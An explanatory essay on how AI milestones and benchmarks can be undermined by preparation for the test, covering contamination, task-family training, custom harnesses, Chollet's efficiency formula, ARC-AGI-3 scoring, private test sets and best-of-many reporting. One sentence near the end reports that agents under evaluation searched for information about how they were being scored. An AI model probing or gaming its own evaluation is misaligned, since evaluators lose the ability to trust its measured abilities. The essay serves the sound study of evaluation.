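# Designing AI milestones that rule out preparation for the test

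## What is task-specific engineering, and why would a milestone forbid it?

An AI milestone is a stated achievement, such as "an AI passes a school mathematics exam", that should give observers evidence about AI ability in general. Forecasters, prize-givers and researchers use milestones because an exam result is easier to observe than general ability. But developers can build or train a program for one exam, and it may then be able to do little else, in which case its pass reveals little about general ability. People who write milestones therefore often forbid task-specific engineering, which covers any data, training, code or design choice aimed at one test or one kind of task.

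Chess is the standard example of task-specific engineering. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in 1979 that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be "programs of general intelligence". In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved by Deep Blue. The Google researcher François Chollet (2019) observed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that neither the program nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games.

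The mistake was natural because, as Chollet points out, nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general intelligence to learn it and could have learned many other things the same way. School exams rest on the same reasoning. It fails for machines because developers can "buy" skill, in Chollet's word, by writing their own knowledge into the program or supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of it being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

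### How developers make and test a model

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a large network of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual stages of a model's development. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad base of information. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of data, such as worked solutions to exam questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, and the training process rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. Developers use this heavily for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers.

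A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To make it work through a long task, engineers put a harness around it, meaning software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. Another common name is scaffold. Anyone who tests such an agent is testing "the harness and the model working together", as the AI company Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it. (Engineers also speak of an evaluation harness, which is the separate software that hands out the tasks and grades the results.)

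A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known right answers and a rule for scoring. Milestones often consist of a benchmark, a pass mark and conditions on who or what may take the test. The best-known threat to a benchmark is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains the benchmark's questions or close copies of them.

### Four levels of preparation

Contamination is only one way to prepare a system for a test. Suppose the milestone is passing a particular school mathematics exam.

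The crudest form of preparation is training the model on the test items. This can happen by accident, as when an exam board posts last summer's paper and mark scheme online and a developer collects them while gathering training text from the web. The model may then give correct answers to problems it could not otherwise solve.

A developer can keep the exam paper out of the training data and still train the model on half a million similar problems. Those problems and the exam questions belong to one task family, a set of tasks that share a format and underlying skills, so that practice on some helps with the rest. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured how much such practice can matter. The researchers tested 56 models on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. Models trained after November 2023 scored on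 average 19 percentage points higher than older ones that had used the same amount of computation in pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems, the newer models' lead disappeared. The older models fine-tuned on these problems also outscored their original versions by slightly more than the newer models had.

This evidence suggests that most of the apparent progress came from extra practice at the kind of question on the test. The evidence is indirect, since most developers of the newer models had not published their training data, and the models were small by present standards. But memorised questions probably don't explain the progress. The researchers took two other benchmarks on which newer models had shown no special advantage and recast them as multiple-choice questions. The newer models then showed an advantage,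 although the content had not changed.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard this sort of practice as cheating. They write that everyone agrees test questions should stay out of the training data, but that training on the test task is acceptable or at least unavoidable. They propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them. This works well for ranking models, but it helps much less with a milestone, which concerns whether one system meets a fixed standard, because more practice would only make that standard easier to meet.

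Engineers may also build a harness for the test without changing the model. For the mathematics exam, the software might sort questions into algebra, geometry and statistics, send the algebra to a symbolic calculator, and add a written reminder that examiners give marks for working. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, gives an example in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with a handcrafted one. On another game, it scored 0% both with and without the harness. Two games cannot show how often this happens, but they show that a near-perfect score may depend on a strategy that people supplied and that does not help on another game.

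The last kind of preparation requires only that the designers know the test, without any exam questions, drilling or special software. The engineers probably sat this sort of exam themselves. They know it contains diagrams, so they improve how the model handles them, and they try several mixtures of pretraining text and keep whichever gets the best marks on past exams. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the makers of the Gemma and Llama 3 models chose their pretraining mixtures after extensive trials against benchmarks. The researchers class this as implicit training on the task, and the border between that and task-specific engineering is blurry. Chollet gives a purer example from the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in human intelligence tests. Its author, Evans, had worked out the abstract solution and written it into the code, so in effect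 the developer was taking the test. Chollet uses the term "developer-aware generalization" for success on tasks that neither the system nor its developers have met before.

Milestone designers have a different condition for each of these.

| Level of preparation | In the mathematics exam | Condition that tries to exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| The system has seen the test items | The paper and its answers are in the training data | A private set, meaning questions that neither developers nor the public can see, or questions newer than the model |
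| It was trained on the same task family | The model has practised on half a million similar problems | A held-out task family, or a ban on prior training for the task |
| It runs in a harness built for the test | Software sorts the questions and supplies exam technique | No custom harness, with the same prompt and tools for every entrant |
| Its designers knew the test | Engineers tuned the system with this exam in mind | Tasks that are new to the developers as well as to the system |

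These conditions are poor substitutes for one another. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't stop developers from training a model on similar problems, and a ban on such training still lets them tailor the harness to the test. A designer who wants a pass to indicate general ability usually has to combine several conditions.

### What a ban is worth

Often there is no reason to forbid preparation. A hospital that wants software to read X-rays should want its makers to train it on X-rays, and the breadth of its other abilities hardly matters. Chollet accepts that skill at a task is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. Preparation becomes a problem when people treat the result as a sign of broader ability. If a system has task-specific knowledge that a human test-taker lacks, its score measures what *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's introduction to its benchmarks, calls "the developer's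 cleverness in encoding that knowledge".

Developers also have a good commercial reason to prepare, because high scores help sell models. The foundation's technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records the common complaint that companies "train to the test" for marketing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, connects the problem to Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistical measure becomes unreliable once people compete on it. Developers will prepare for a milestone that attracts attention unless something prevents it.

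A short calculation shows how much is at stake. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a system is either general or narrow, and that a general one passes the mathematics exam with probability 0.9. A narrow one passes with probability 0.6 if its developers may prepare it, and with probability 0.05 if they may not. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two chances of passing:

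- preparation allowed: 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5
- preparation barred: 0.9 / 0.05 = 18

A pass is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a general system as from a narrow one when preparation is allowed, and 18 times as likely when it is barred. An observer who began by giving the system a 10% chance of being general should raise that to about 14% after a pass if preparation was allowed, and to about 67% if it was barred, even though the exam and the mark are the same.

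The example favors the ban by assuming that the general system's chance of passing stays at 0.9. A rule against all earlier practice in school mathematics would probably lower that chance too. If it fell to 0.5, the ratio would drop from 18 to 10. A pass would still be good evidence, but a failure would be weaker evidence that the system was narrow, and the milestone might be reached long after the ability it was supposed to signal.

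The figure of 18 also assumes that developers obey the ban. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the narrow system's developers broke it undetected. That system's chance of passing becomes 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.105, and the ratio falls to about 8.6. If the chance of an undetected breach is 50%, the ratio falls below 3, and most of the benefit of the ban is lost.

A condition is useful only to the extent that someone can check it, and some are far easier to check than others. An exam board can keep its questions secret. Testers who run a model themselves know what harness they are using, although the company may be running other tools that they cannot see. It is harder still to check what went into the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed. *Position: Language Model Developers Should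 Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that most models have no public figures on how far their training data overlap with the tests, and that outsiders cannot measure the overlap directly without the data.

Even the people who run a test may be unable to tell whether anyone prepared for it deliberately. The foundation says in *ARC Prize 2025* that exposure to similar public material was inflating AI scores on its first two benchmarks, despite their private test sets, but that it cannot determine whether this was accidental or intentional. For its official ranking on the third benchmark, it promises to discount gains from direct targeting, but only "to the extent possible".

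## What does Chollet's criterion of skill-acquisition efficiency require?

The conditions in the table above all forbid some kind of preparation, but in 2019 Chollet proposed measuring preparation instead. Under his criterion, a system earns credit for the new skill it gains and loses credit for the built-in knowledge and practice it needed to gain it. He calls this skill-acquisition efficiency and offers it as a working definition of intelligence, though not as the only valid one.

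His argument has three steps:

1. Developers can buy as much skill as they like, through built-in knowledge or practice, at a task they know in advance.
2. A high score on such a task therefore doesn't show that the system is intelligent.
3. A test of intelligence must therefore compare the skill a system gains with what it knew at the start, what it practiced on, and how far the test departs from the practice.

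To support the first step, Chollet describes a program that plays a video game using a lookup table. The table stores situations with a good move for each, and in a new situation the program plays the move stored for the most similar one. The program can barely generalize, but if developers can generate unlimited examples of the game, they can make it play well just by adding entries to the table.

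The second step depends on distinguishing a process from its product. The engineer who wrote a solver such as ANALOGY by hand did the intelligent part, and the program is only the result. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task itself consists of learning many new tasks.

That conclusion is somewhat too strong for milestones. The lookup table proves that a system can have high skill and almost no general ability, but a milestone only has to shift an observer's estimate. How far it does so depends on how hard it is to produce the skill through preparation. This turned out to be easy for chess but hard for driving. Chollet cites a project in which 30 million training situations were too few for a model to learn to drive by imitation alone. When a task is too varied for developers to cover with examples, a pass is decent evidence even without a ban on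 preparation.

### Counting what the developers knew

Researchers usually say that a system generalizes if it handles cases that were not in its training data. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization. It does not account for knowledge that the developers built into the system. Suppose an engineer studies 500 photographs of cats and dogs and then writes rules by hand for telling them apart. The program has had no training, so every photograph counts as new to it, including the 500 the engineer studied.

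Developer-aware generalization closes this gap by treating the developer as part of the system, so only photographs outside the 500 count as new. This standard also disqualifies the video-game benchmarks CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, in which a program must play levels it has never seen. Chollet objects that developers knew the game and had the software that generates its levels, so they could generate as many practice levels as they wanted. He would rather train a system on one game and measure how much experience it needs to learn related games that its developers don't know about.

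Others had the basic idea earlier, and Chollet credits several of them. In a 2017 survey of AI evaluation, José Hernández-Orallo, paraphrasing the AI pioneer John McCarthy, described the aim of the field as machines that can do tasks they have never seen and for which nobody has prepared them. The Lovelace test, which Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed in 2001, also involves the machine's designers. A machine passes if it can repeatedly produce something and its designers, with all their knowledge and resources, can't explain how. This requirement differs from Chollet's, and neural networks make it easier to meet because their developers often can't explain a particular output, even when they have trained the network for exactly that task.

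Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" contrasts more sharply with Chollet's criterion. It is the sum of the rewards an agent would earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler environments. The score depends only on the agent's behavior, so a fast learner gets the same score as a program that behaves identically because its designers wrote everything in. Chollet's own objection is that no single absolute scale makes sense. He thinks a tester has to choose a range of tasks first, and that for now it should be the range of human tasks.

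### The formula

In Chollet's set-up, a learning system practices on a task and then produces a "skill program", which takes the test without learning anything further. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games would be the learning system, and a chess network it trained would be the skill program. Chollet would attribute the skill at chess to the network and intelligence to the algorithm that trained it.

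Chollet uses algorithmic information theory to measure knowledge and practice in the same unit. The theory measures the information in a piece of data by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million zeros contain little information because a very short program can print them, while a million random coin tosses contain about a million bits because the program has to list them. H(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*. H(*x* | *y*) is the length when the program receives *y* as an input, and it is small when *y* already contains most of the information in *x*.

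The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \cdot \frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

The average runs over all tasks *T* in the chosen scope. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the tester places on reaching that level. *C* is a curriculum, or possible course of practice, and *p* is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system solves the task, so a system that learns the task half the time gets less credit than one that always learns it.

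The fraction at the end matters most. Let *S* be the shortest program that reaches the required skill, and *A*₀ the learning system before it practices.

**Priors** (*P*) are the share of the solution that the system contains at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

Only relevant knowledge counts. A system that knows French has almost no more priors about chess than one that doesn't.

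**Experience** (*E*) is the relevant new information that practice offers. At each step *t*, the tester asks how much the latest data *d* could shorten the missing part of the solution, given what the system knows by then, and adds up the answers:

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \left[H(S \mid A_t) - H(S \mid A_t, d_t)\right]$$

A lesson counts each time the system encounters it until the system learns it, so a fast learner has it counted only once.

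**Generalization difficulty** (*GD*) is the share of the solution still missing after one takes into account both the initial system and *R*, the shortest program that does perfectly on the practice material:

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid R, A_0)}{H(S)}$$

Chollet's wording describes generalization difficulty as the share that *R* and the system explain, but his equation gives the share they leave unexplained, and the rest of his argument depends on the equation. In his example of labeled points on a line, the practice data are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". Roughly the shortest rule that fits both points is "true if above zero". If the test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both practice points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest rule that fits the practice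 data is a poor guide to the test.

### Two systems with the same score

Suppose two systems both reach the required skill on one task, whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. To simplify the calculation, assume the task has a value of 1 and each system follows a single course of practice that always succeeds. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Drilled system | Quick learner |
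|---|---|---|
| Solution bits present at the start | 600 | 200 |
| Priors | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Relevant bits offered in practice, repeats included | 1,400 | 800 |
| Experience | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Bits still missing given the initial system and the simplest lesson from practice | 200 | 500 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Efficiency | 0.2 / (0.6 + 1.4) = 0.1 | 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 |

The quick learner and the drilled system would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but by Chollet's measure the quick learner is five times as intelligent on this task. The drilled system lacked only 400 bits at the start, but it took in just part of each lesson, so its trainers had to offer 1,400 bits' worth of lessons.

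Built-in knowledge also lowers the score, both by increasing the denominator and by leaving less of the solution to be found, which decreases the numerator. If developers build in the whole solution, the priors are 1, the generalization difficulty is 0, and the system scores zero however well it performs.

### Why nobody can compute it

No real system can be added to that table, because no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a given output. Suppose a program could do this. An engineer could use it to write a second program that checks strings one by one until it finds one whose shortest program is longer than a billion bits, then prints that string. The second program would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, so the first program can't exist.

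Researchers can find an upper limit on the length of the shortest solution. If someone writes a 900-bit solution, the shortest is at most 900 bits. But the formula subtracts and divides these lengths, so upper limits on them don't give a limit on the result. The scope may also contain infinitely many tasks, and somebody has to decide how much each is worth. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'*, a 2022 blog post, raises the same doubt about the shortest solution and does not accept the definition if it depends on one.

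Chollet wanted researchers to look for a computable approximation of his formula, and in the meantime he drew practical rules from it. A good test should require developer-aware generalization and avoid tasks for which anyone can generate endless practice material. It should list the knowledge it assumes and allow only about as much practice as a person would need. People should compare only systems with similar priors, since measuring priors exactly is impractical.

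Chollet's own benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, follows most of these rules. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. That limits experience within a puzzle, but the score is still the share of puzzles solved. Chollet listed this as a weakness and suggested that a better test would let the solver keep asking for examples and score the solver by how much feedback it needed.

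### Relative Human Action Efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that suggestion, because a player has to use moves to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. Its score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number people needed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts any input that affects the game as an action, but does not count reasoning or tool calls between moves.

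The human figure for each level comes from people playing the game for the first time. Testers rank those who completed the level by number of actions and take the middle person, or the slower of the middle two. If *h* is that person's count and *a* is the AI's count, then:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 10 it scores 100%. Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count for more. An AI that leaves levels unfinished can't score more than the combined weight of the levels it completed. The total score is the average over all games.

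Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An AI needs 8, 10, 20 and 100 actions on the first four levels and never finishes the fifth.

| Level | AI actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1.15 (capped, from 1.56) | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 5 | unfinished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

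The game score is 3.94/15, or about 26%. If the AI had earned the maximum of 1.15 on all four finished levels, the weighted average would be 77%, but the limit for unfinished games would cut it to 10/15, or 67%.

The foundation has described the cap in two ways. The equation in the benchmark's technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.15², or about 1.32. The paper's text, the scoring rules and an April 14, 2026 entry in the changelog of ARC Prize's software toolkit all limit the level score itself to 1.15. In the example above, the choice changes the result by about one percentage point.

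When the benchmark came out, each level's score was capped at 100%, and the human figure came from the second-best player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why both changed that April. In at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blind could rule out the shortest solution, so using the second-best player's result partly rewarded luck. The cap also meant that an AI that beat the human figure on every level but one couldn't reach 100% for the game. Together, the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

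The forum user momom2 objects in *momom2's shortform* that the metric penalizes any performance below the human level and hides any above it, which makes it nearly a yes-or-no test in practice. The complaint about the top end is correct, since an AI that uses about 7% fewer actions than the human figure already gets the maximum score for a level. At the lower end, the foundation chose to square the ratio of human to AI actions. Chollet's formula does not square experience, and a plain ratio would give 50% instead of 25% to an AI that needed twice as many actions. But some scores do fall in the middle of the range. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

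The human figure for each level is based only on people who completed that level. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). An AI that matches the human figure on every level is therefore doing better than a typical member of the public who came to the testing center.

For a milestone, though, the main limitation is that the count starts when the game starts. In Chollet's formula, it measures part of *E* and leaves out *P*. An AI that has practiced on a million similar games gets the same score as one that has never seen such a game if both finish in 12 moves. The exemption for reasoning matters too, because although a person can also think ahead without adding to the count, software may be able to work through thousands of possible moves before making one. Chollet mentions that a definition could also include efficiency in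 computing power, time and energy, and the action count ignores all three.

### Does pretraining count as experience?

The action count's largest omission is pretraining. Before it is tested on any puzzle, a current model has processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime. The hardest question for the criterion is whether this should count against the model.

Chollet's formula allows two treatments of pretraining text, depending on when the tester starts measuring. If measurement starts before pretraining, the text counts as experience. If it starts afterwards, whatever the model retained from the text counts as part of its priors. Both terms are in the denominator, so pretraining lowers the model's score either way, although by different amounts. The experience term includes every lesson the model had to see several times. The priors term includes only what the model retained,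 but the initial system then already contains more of the solution, so the generalization difficulty also falls, which lowers the score further.

The usual defense of pretraining is an analogy with evolution. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network starts from random numbers. On this view, pretraining makes up for the evolution the network never had, and since nobody counts evolution against a person who takes a test, nobody should count pretraining against a model.

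Chollet can reply with his account of evolution. He argues that natural selection passes on information very slowly, and only about things that affect survival and stay the same for long periods. So people can't be born with much knowledge that other species lack. He relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that lists four kinds of innate assumption: that the world contains solid objects, that some of them are agents with goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that space has a basic geometry. Humans share most of this with other primates. Pretraining text, by contrast, contains algebra lessons, chess openings and explanations of logic puzzles. This reply seems right, at least about specific knowledge.

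It is less convincing about the ability to learn. Chollet doesn't want to correct for innate learning strategies, such as the assumption that events have causes, because he regards them as intelligence itself. Pretraining may well give a model some of these strategies along with facts. The same weights hold both, and nobody knows how to separate them. He concedes that the boundary between knowledge and learning strategies is partly subjective even in people, since the brain's machinery for navigation could count as knowledge about space or as a special way of learning about it. The formula doesn't separate the two either, because the priors term covers everything in the initial system, including its method of learning.

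A second analogy compares pretraining with schooling. The human figures for ARC-AGI-3 come from adults in the general public who had never seen the games but had decades of experience, and some had presumably spent much of that time playing video games. As *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* points out, someone who has played 100 first-person shooters will pick up the next one quickly. The action count leaves out this experience, just as it leaves out models' pretraining. Chollet's solution is to build tests from material on which schooling gives no advantage. He expected that practice on his grid puzzles wouldn't help people much, but he noted that someone would have to check. That assumption seems less safe for games with controls and levels.

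Both analogies also leave a difference in the amount of practice. Professional Dota 2 players spend less than ten years learning the game, by the blog post's estimate, while OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play.

Pretraining should probably count against a model to the extent that it bears on the test. Chollet's formula supports this, since its priors include only knowledge that shortens the solution. A model should lose no credit on a grid puzzle for having read a lot of history, but it should lose a great deal for having trained on a million grid puzzles. Asking how much the pretraining bears on the test is better than asking whether there was any, but it is harder to answer, because someone has to know what was in the data and judge how close it comes to the test. Adding the length of the program to the score, as the Hutter Prize for text compression does, is easier, but it counts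 knowledge of history as well as knowledge of puzzles.

### What changes when data has a price

A few researchers have removed pretraining completely. CompressARC, a solver by Isaac Liao, is a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers. As ARC Prize describes it, the network starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve, for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

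In March 2026 mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, reported a much higher score with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had no language pretraining and trained only on roughly 1,000 puzzles, for an hour and a half. The 67 cents covers both training and answering. Many language models have scored higher on the same benchmark, but mvakde argues that the usual chart of score against cost per puzzle makes them look cheap because it leaves out the cost of pretraining. mvakde also argues that with unlimited training a developer can make any test set familiar. On a chart that included all the data and computing a system had ever used, the small transformer would be among the most efficient entries.

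The network that scored 44% trained on the worked examples from all the evaluation puzzles together, though not on the hidden answers. Critics called this unrealistic, since a person meets puzzles one at a time. When mvakde trained the network on each puzzle separately, the score fell to 20%, the same as CompressARC's. So more than half of the 44% score depended on training on other puzzles.

Design choices mattered about as much. The network receives built-in signals for each cell's position in its grid and for the puzzle it belongs to. Without either signal, the score dropped to 24%. The training also used copies of the puzzles with the colors swapped or the grids turned, which only helps if the designer knows that the rules usually still hold after such changes. mvakde dislikes these altered copies and hopes to remove them. In Chollet's terms, these design choices are priors from a developer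 who knew the benchmark, and a price in cents doesn't account for them.

The solver also can't do anything except grid puzzles, which makes it a useful warning for anyone who would base a milestone on efficiency alone. Counting training data against a system removes the advantage of a model trained on a vast range of data, and a very narrow system can then score highest. The formula avoids this only because it averages over a wide scope of tasks, and a designer who counts data on a single family of puzzles has left out that average.

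### Are human priors the right standard?

Chollet wants tests to assume only Core Knowledge. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* doubts that ARC meets this standard. It calls ARC's grids anthropocentric because they suit human eyes, and argues that a plain list would be more natural for a general reasoner. On this view, the benchmark partly tests whether a machine shares human habits of vision.

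Chollet accepts that the standard is human-centered and argues that every standard has to be centered on something. Human intelligence is specialized: people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest possible algorithms. A test that covered all conceivable problems would measure little that people care about. This argument is a good defense of choosing human tasks but a weaker one of the particular list of priors. He admits that psychologists haven't settled what humans know at birth and that ARC may not capture it well. For a milestone, a mismatch in priors mostly produces failures that are hard to interpret, because a machine that fails by not seeing shapes the way people do may still learn quickly elsewhere.

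### Do results matter more than efficiency?

A more basic objection is that efficiency does not matter, because anyone who wants theorems will care about the proofs and not about how much training they took. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by the low ARC-AGI-3 scores of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

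Chollet would agree, as long as theorems are the goal. He would disagree about what the proof shows about other abilities. The objection has some force here, because nobody could have trained the model on a solution that didn't exist. A new proof therefore meets much of the developer-aware standard, even without an accounting of the training data. It is weaker evidence of ability in fields outside mathematics, where software can't check the answers and so can't supply endless practice.

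The low game scores are weaker evidence for Chollet's side than they first appear. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the scores tripled when the model could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as it played. Part of the gap between the mathematics and the games therefore came from the harness. By December, Faisal (2026) had reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a special test setup. An average of 100% means that the model used about as few moves as the people who solved the games, but a model could get the same score with any amount of practice on similar games beforehand.

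## Does keeping the test questions secret keep a milestone informative?

Nobody can yet measure how much preparation went into a large model, so most test designers keep the questions secret to try to prevent the crudest kind, training on the questions themselves. How secret a question stays depends on who holds it, whose computers run the model and what the developer learns after the test.

| | Public set | Semi-private set | Private set |
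|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the questions and answers | Everyone | The organizer | The organizer |
| Who runs the model | Anyone, often its developer | The organizer, by sending questions to the company's computers | The organizer, on its own computers |
| What the developer can see afterwards | Everything | The score, and any questions the company kept as they came in | The score |

A closed model can't normally take a private test in this strict sense. Its weights stay on computers that the company controls, so the organizer has to send the questions there. Unless the company hands over the model, or the two sides use secure hardware that neither can look into, the organizer can offer only a semi-private test. Organizers often still call these test sets private.

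### A secret copy of a public test

GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, has been public since 2021. To test how much secrecy can change a score, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, had people write a new test in the same style, called GSM1k, and did not publish it (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). A model that had memorized GSM8K questions should do worse on GSM1k.

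The comparison is fair only if the two tests are equally hard, so the team put most of its work into matching their difficulty. For each new problem, the writers saw three GSM8K problems of about the same difficulty and wrote without language models. Other people then solved the problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if their answers differed from the intended one. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this step and a quality audit. The team kept 1,205 of these so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

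People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 problems from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. Two older language models that could not have trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

The worst-affected models scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on the public test. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did better on the public test, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral removed the test questions from the training data of its largest model alone, so they think it more likely that strong models can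 solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Memorized questions explain only part of the drops. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they have trained on, so the team measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8K questions. Models that assigned them a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. One Mistral-based model had among the largest drops although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had hardly any drop, although their published training data contain a few GSM8K questions. Some developers may instead have collected similar problems for training, or released the model version that did best on GSM8K.

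A gap of 8% could let a weaker model pass a milestone it would otherwise fail, but the best models would have passed either version. The experiment also can't detect the kind of practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied, because GSM1k resembles GSM8K so closely that training on similar problems would raise both scores.

Zhang and colleagues planned to keep testing major new models and to publish the questions by June 2025. By June 2024 the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, which left little room to compare them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a harder test that measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The model scored 39% on a new version that OpenAI built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit, so earlier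 exposure may not explain the whole gap.

### How secret questions get out

Testing a closed model means giving its company the questions, which can then end up in the training data without anyone intending to cheat. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to several companies. They believed that the companies don't usually train on questions they receive this way, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published research on closed models and compared it with OpenAI's policy on the use of customers' data. They found that researchers had sent benchmark questions under terms that allowed the company to train on them, sometimes when they could easily have avoided it.

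A partial leak can raise a score substantially. Suppose a model can solve 50% of a test's questions without having seen them, and a fifth of the questions have leaked with their answers. If it gets all the leaked questions right and half of the rest, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%.

Funders and partners may also receive the questions directly, as happened with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI.

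A model with internet access can look up an answer during the test, even if it has never seen the question. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* defends allowing web search on the grounds that the problems are unpublished and that reading mathematics papers is legitimate. But problem writers can't know everything in print. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that no model had solved until GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding it is a useful research skill, but not the one the author set out to test. Models may also look for information about the test itself. An investigation published in August 2026 by the evaluator METR found that agents under evaluation in July had looked for information about how they were being scored.

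### Picking the best of many attempts

A developer can also raise its score without learning a single question, by submitting many versions of a model and announcing only the best result. Suppose that a test has 100 questions and that every version has a 50% chance of solving each one. The score of one version then varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05,$$

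or 5 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The developer can therefore expect to announce 50 + 1.87 × 5, or about 59%, although no version is better than any other.

| Versions submitted | Expected best score, 100 questions | Chance that at least one version reaches 60% | Expected best score, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
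| 1 | 50% | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 13% | 52% |
| 20 | 59% | 44% | 53% |
| 100 | 63% | 94% | 54% |

The third column, for the 100-question test, matters most for a milestone with a pass mark. If the mark is 60%, a single version passes by luck about one time in 35, but a developer with 20 versions has nearly an even chance that at least one will pass. Longer tests reduce the problem considerably. It is also smaller when the versions are closely related, because they tend to get the same questions right. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the expected gain from 20 versions falls from about 9 points to about 7.

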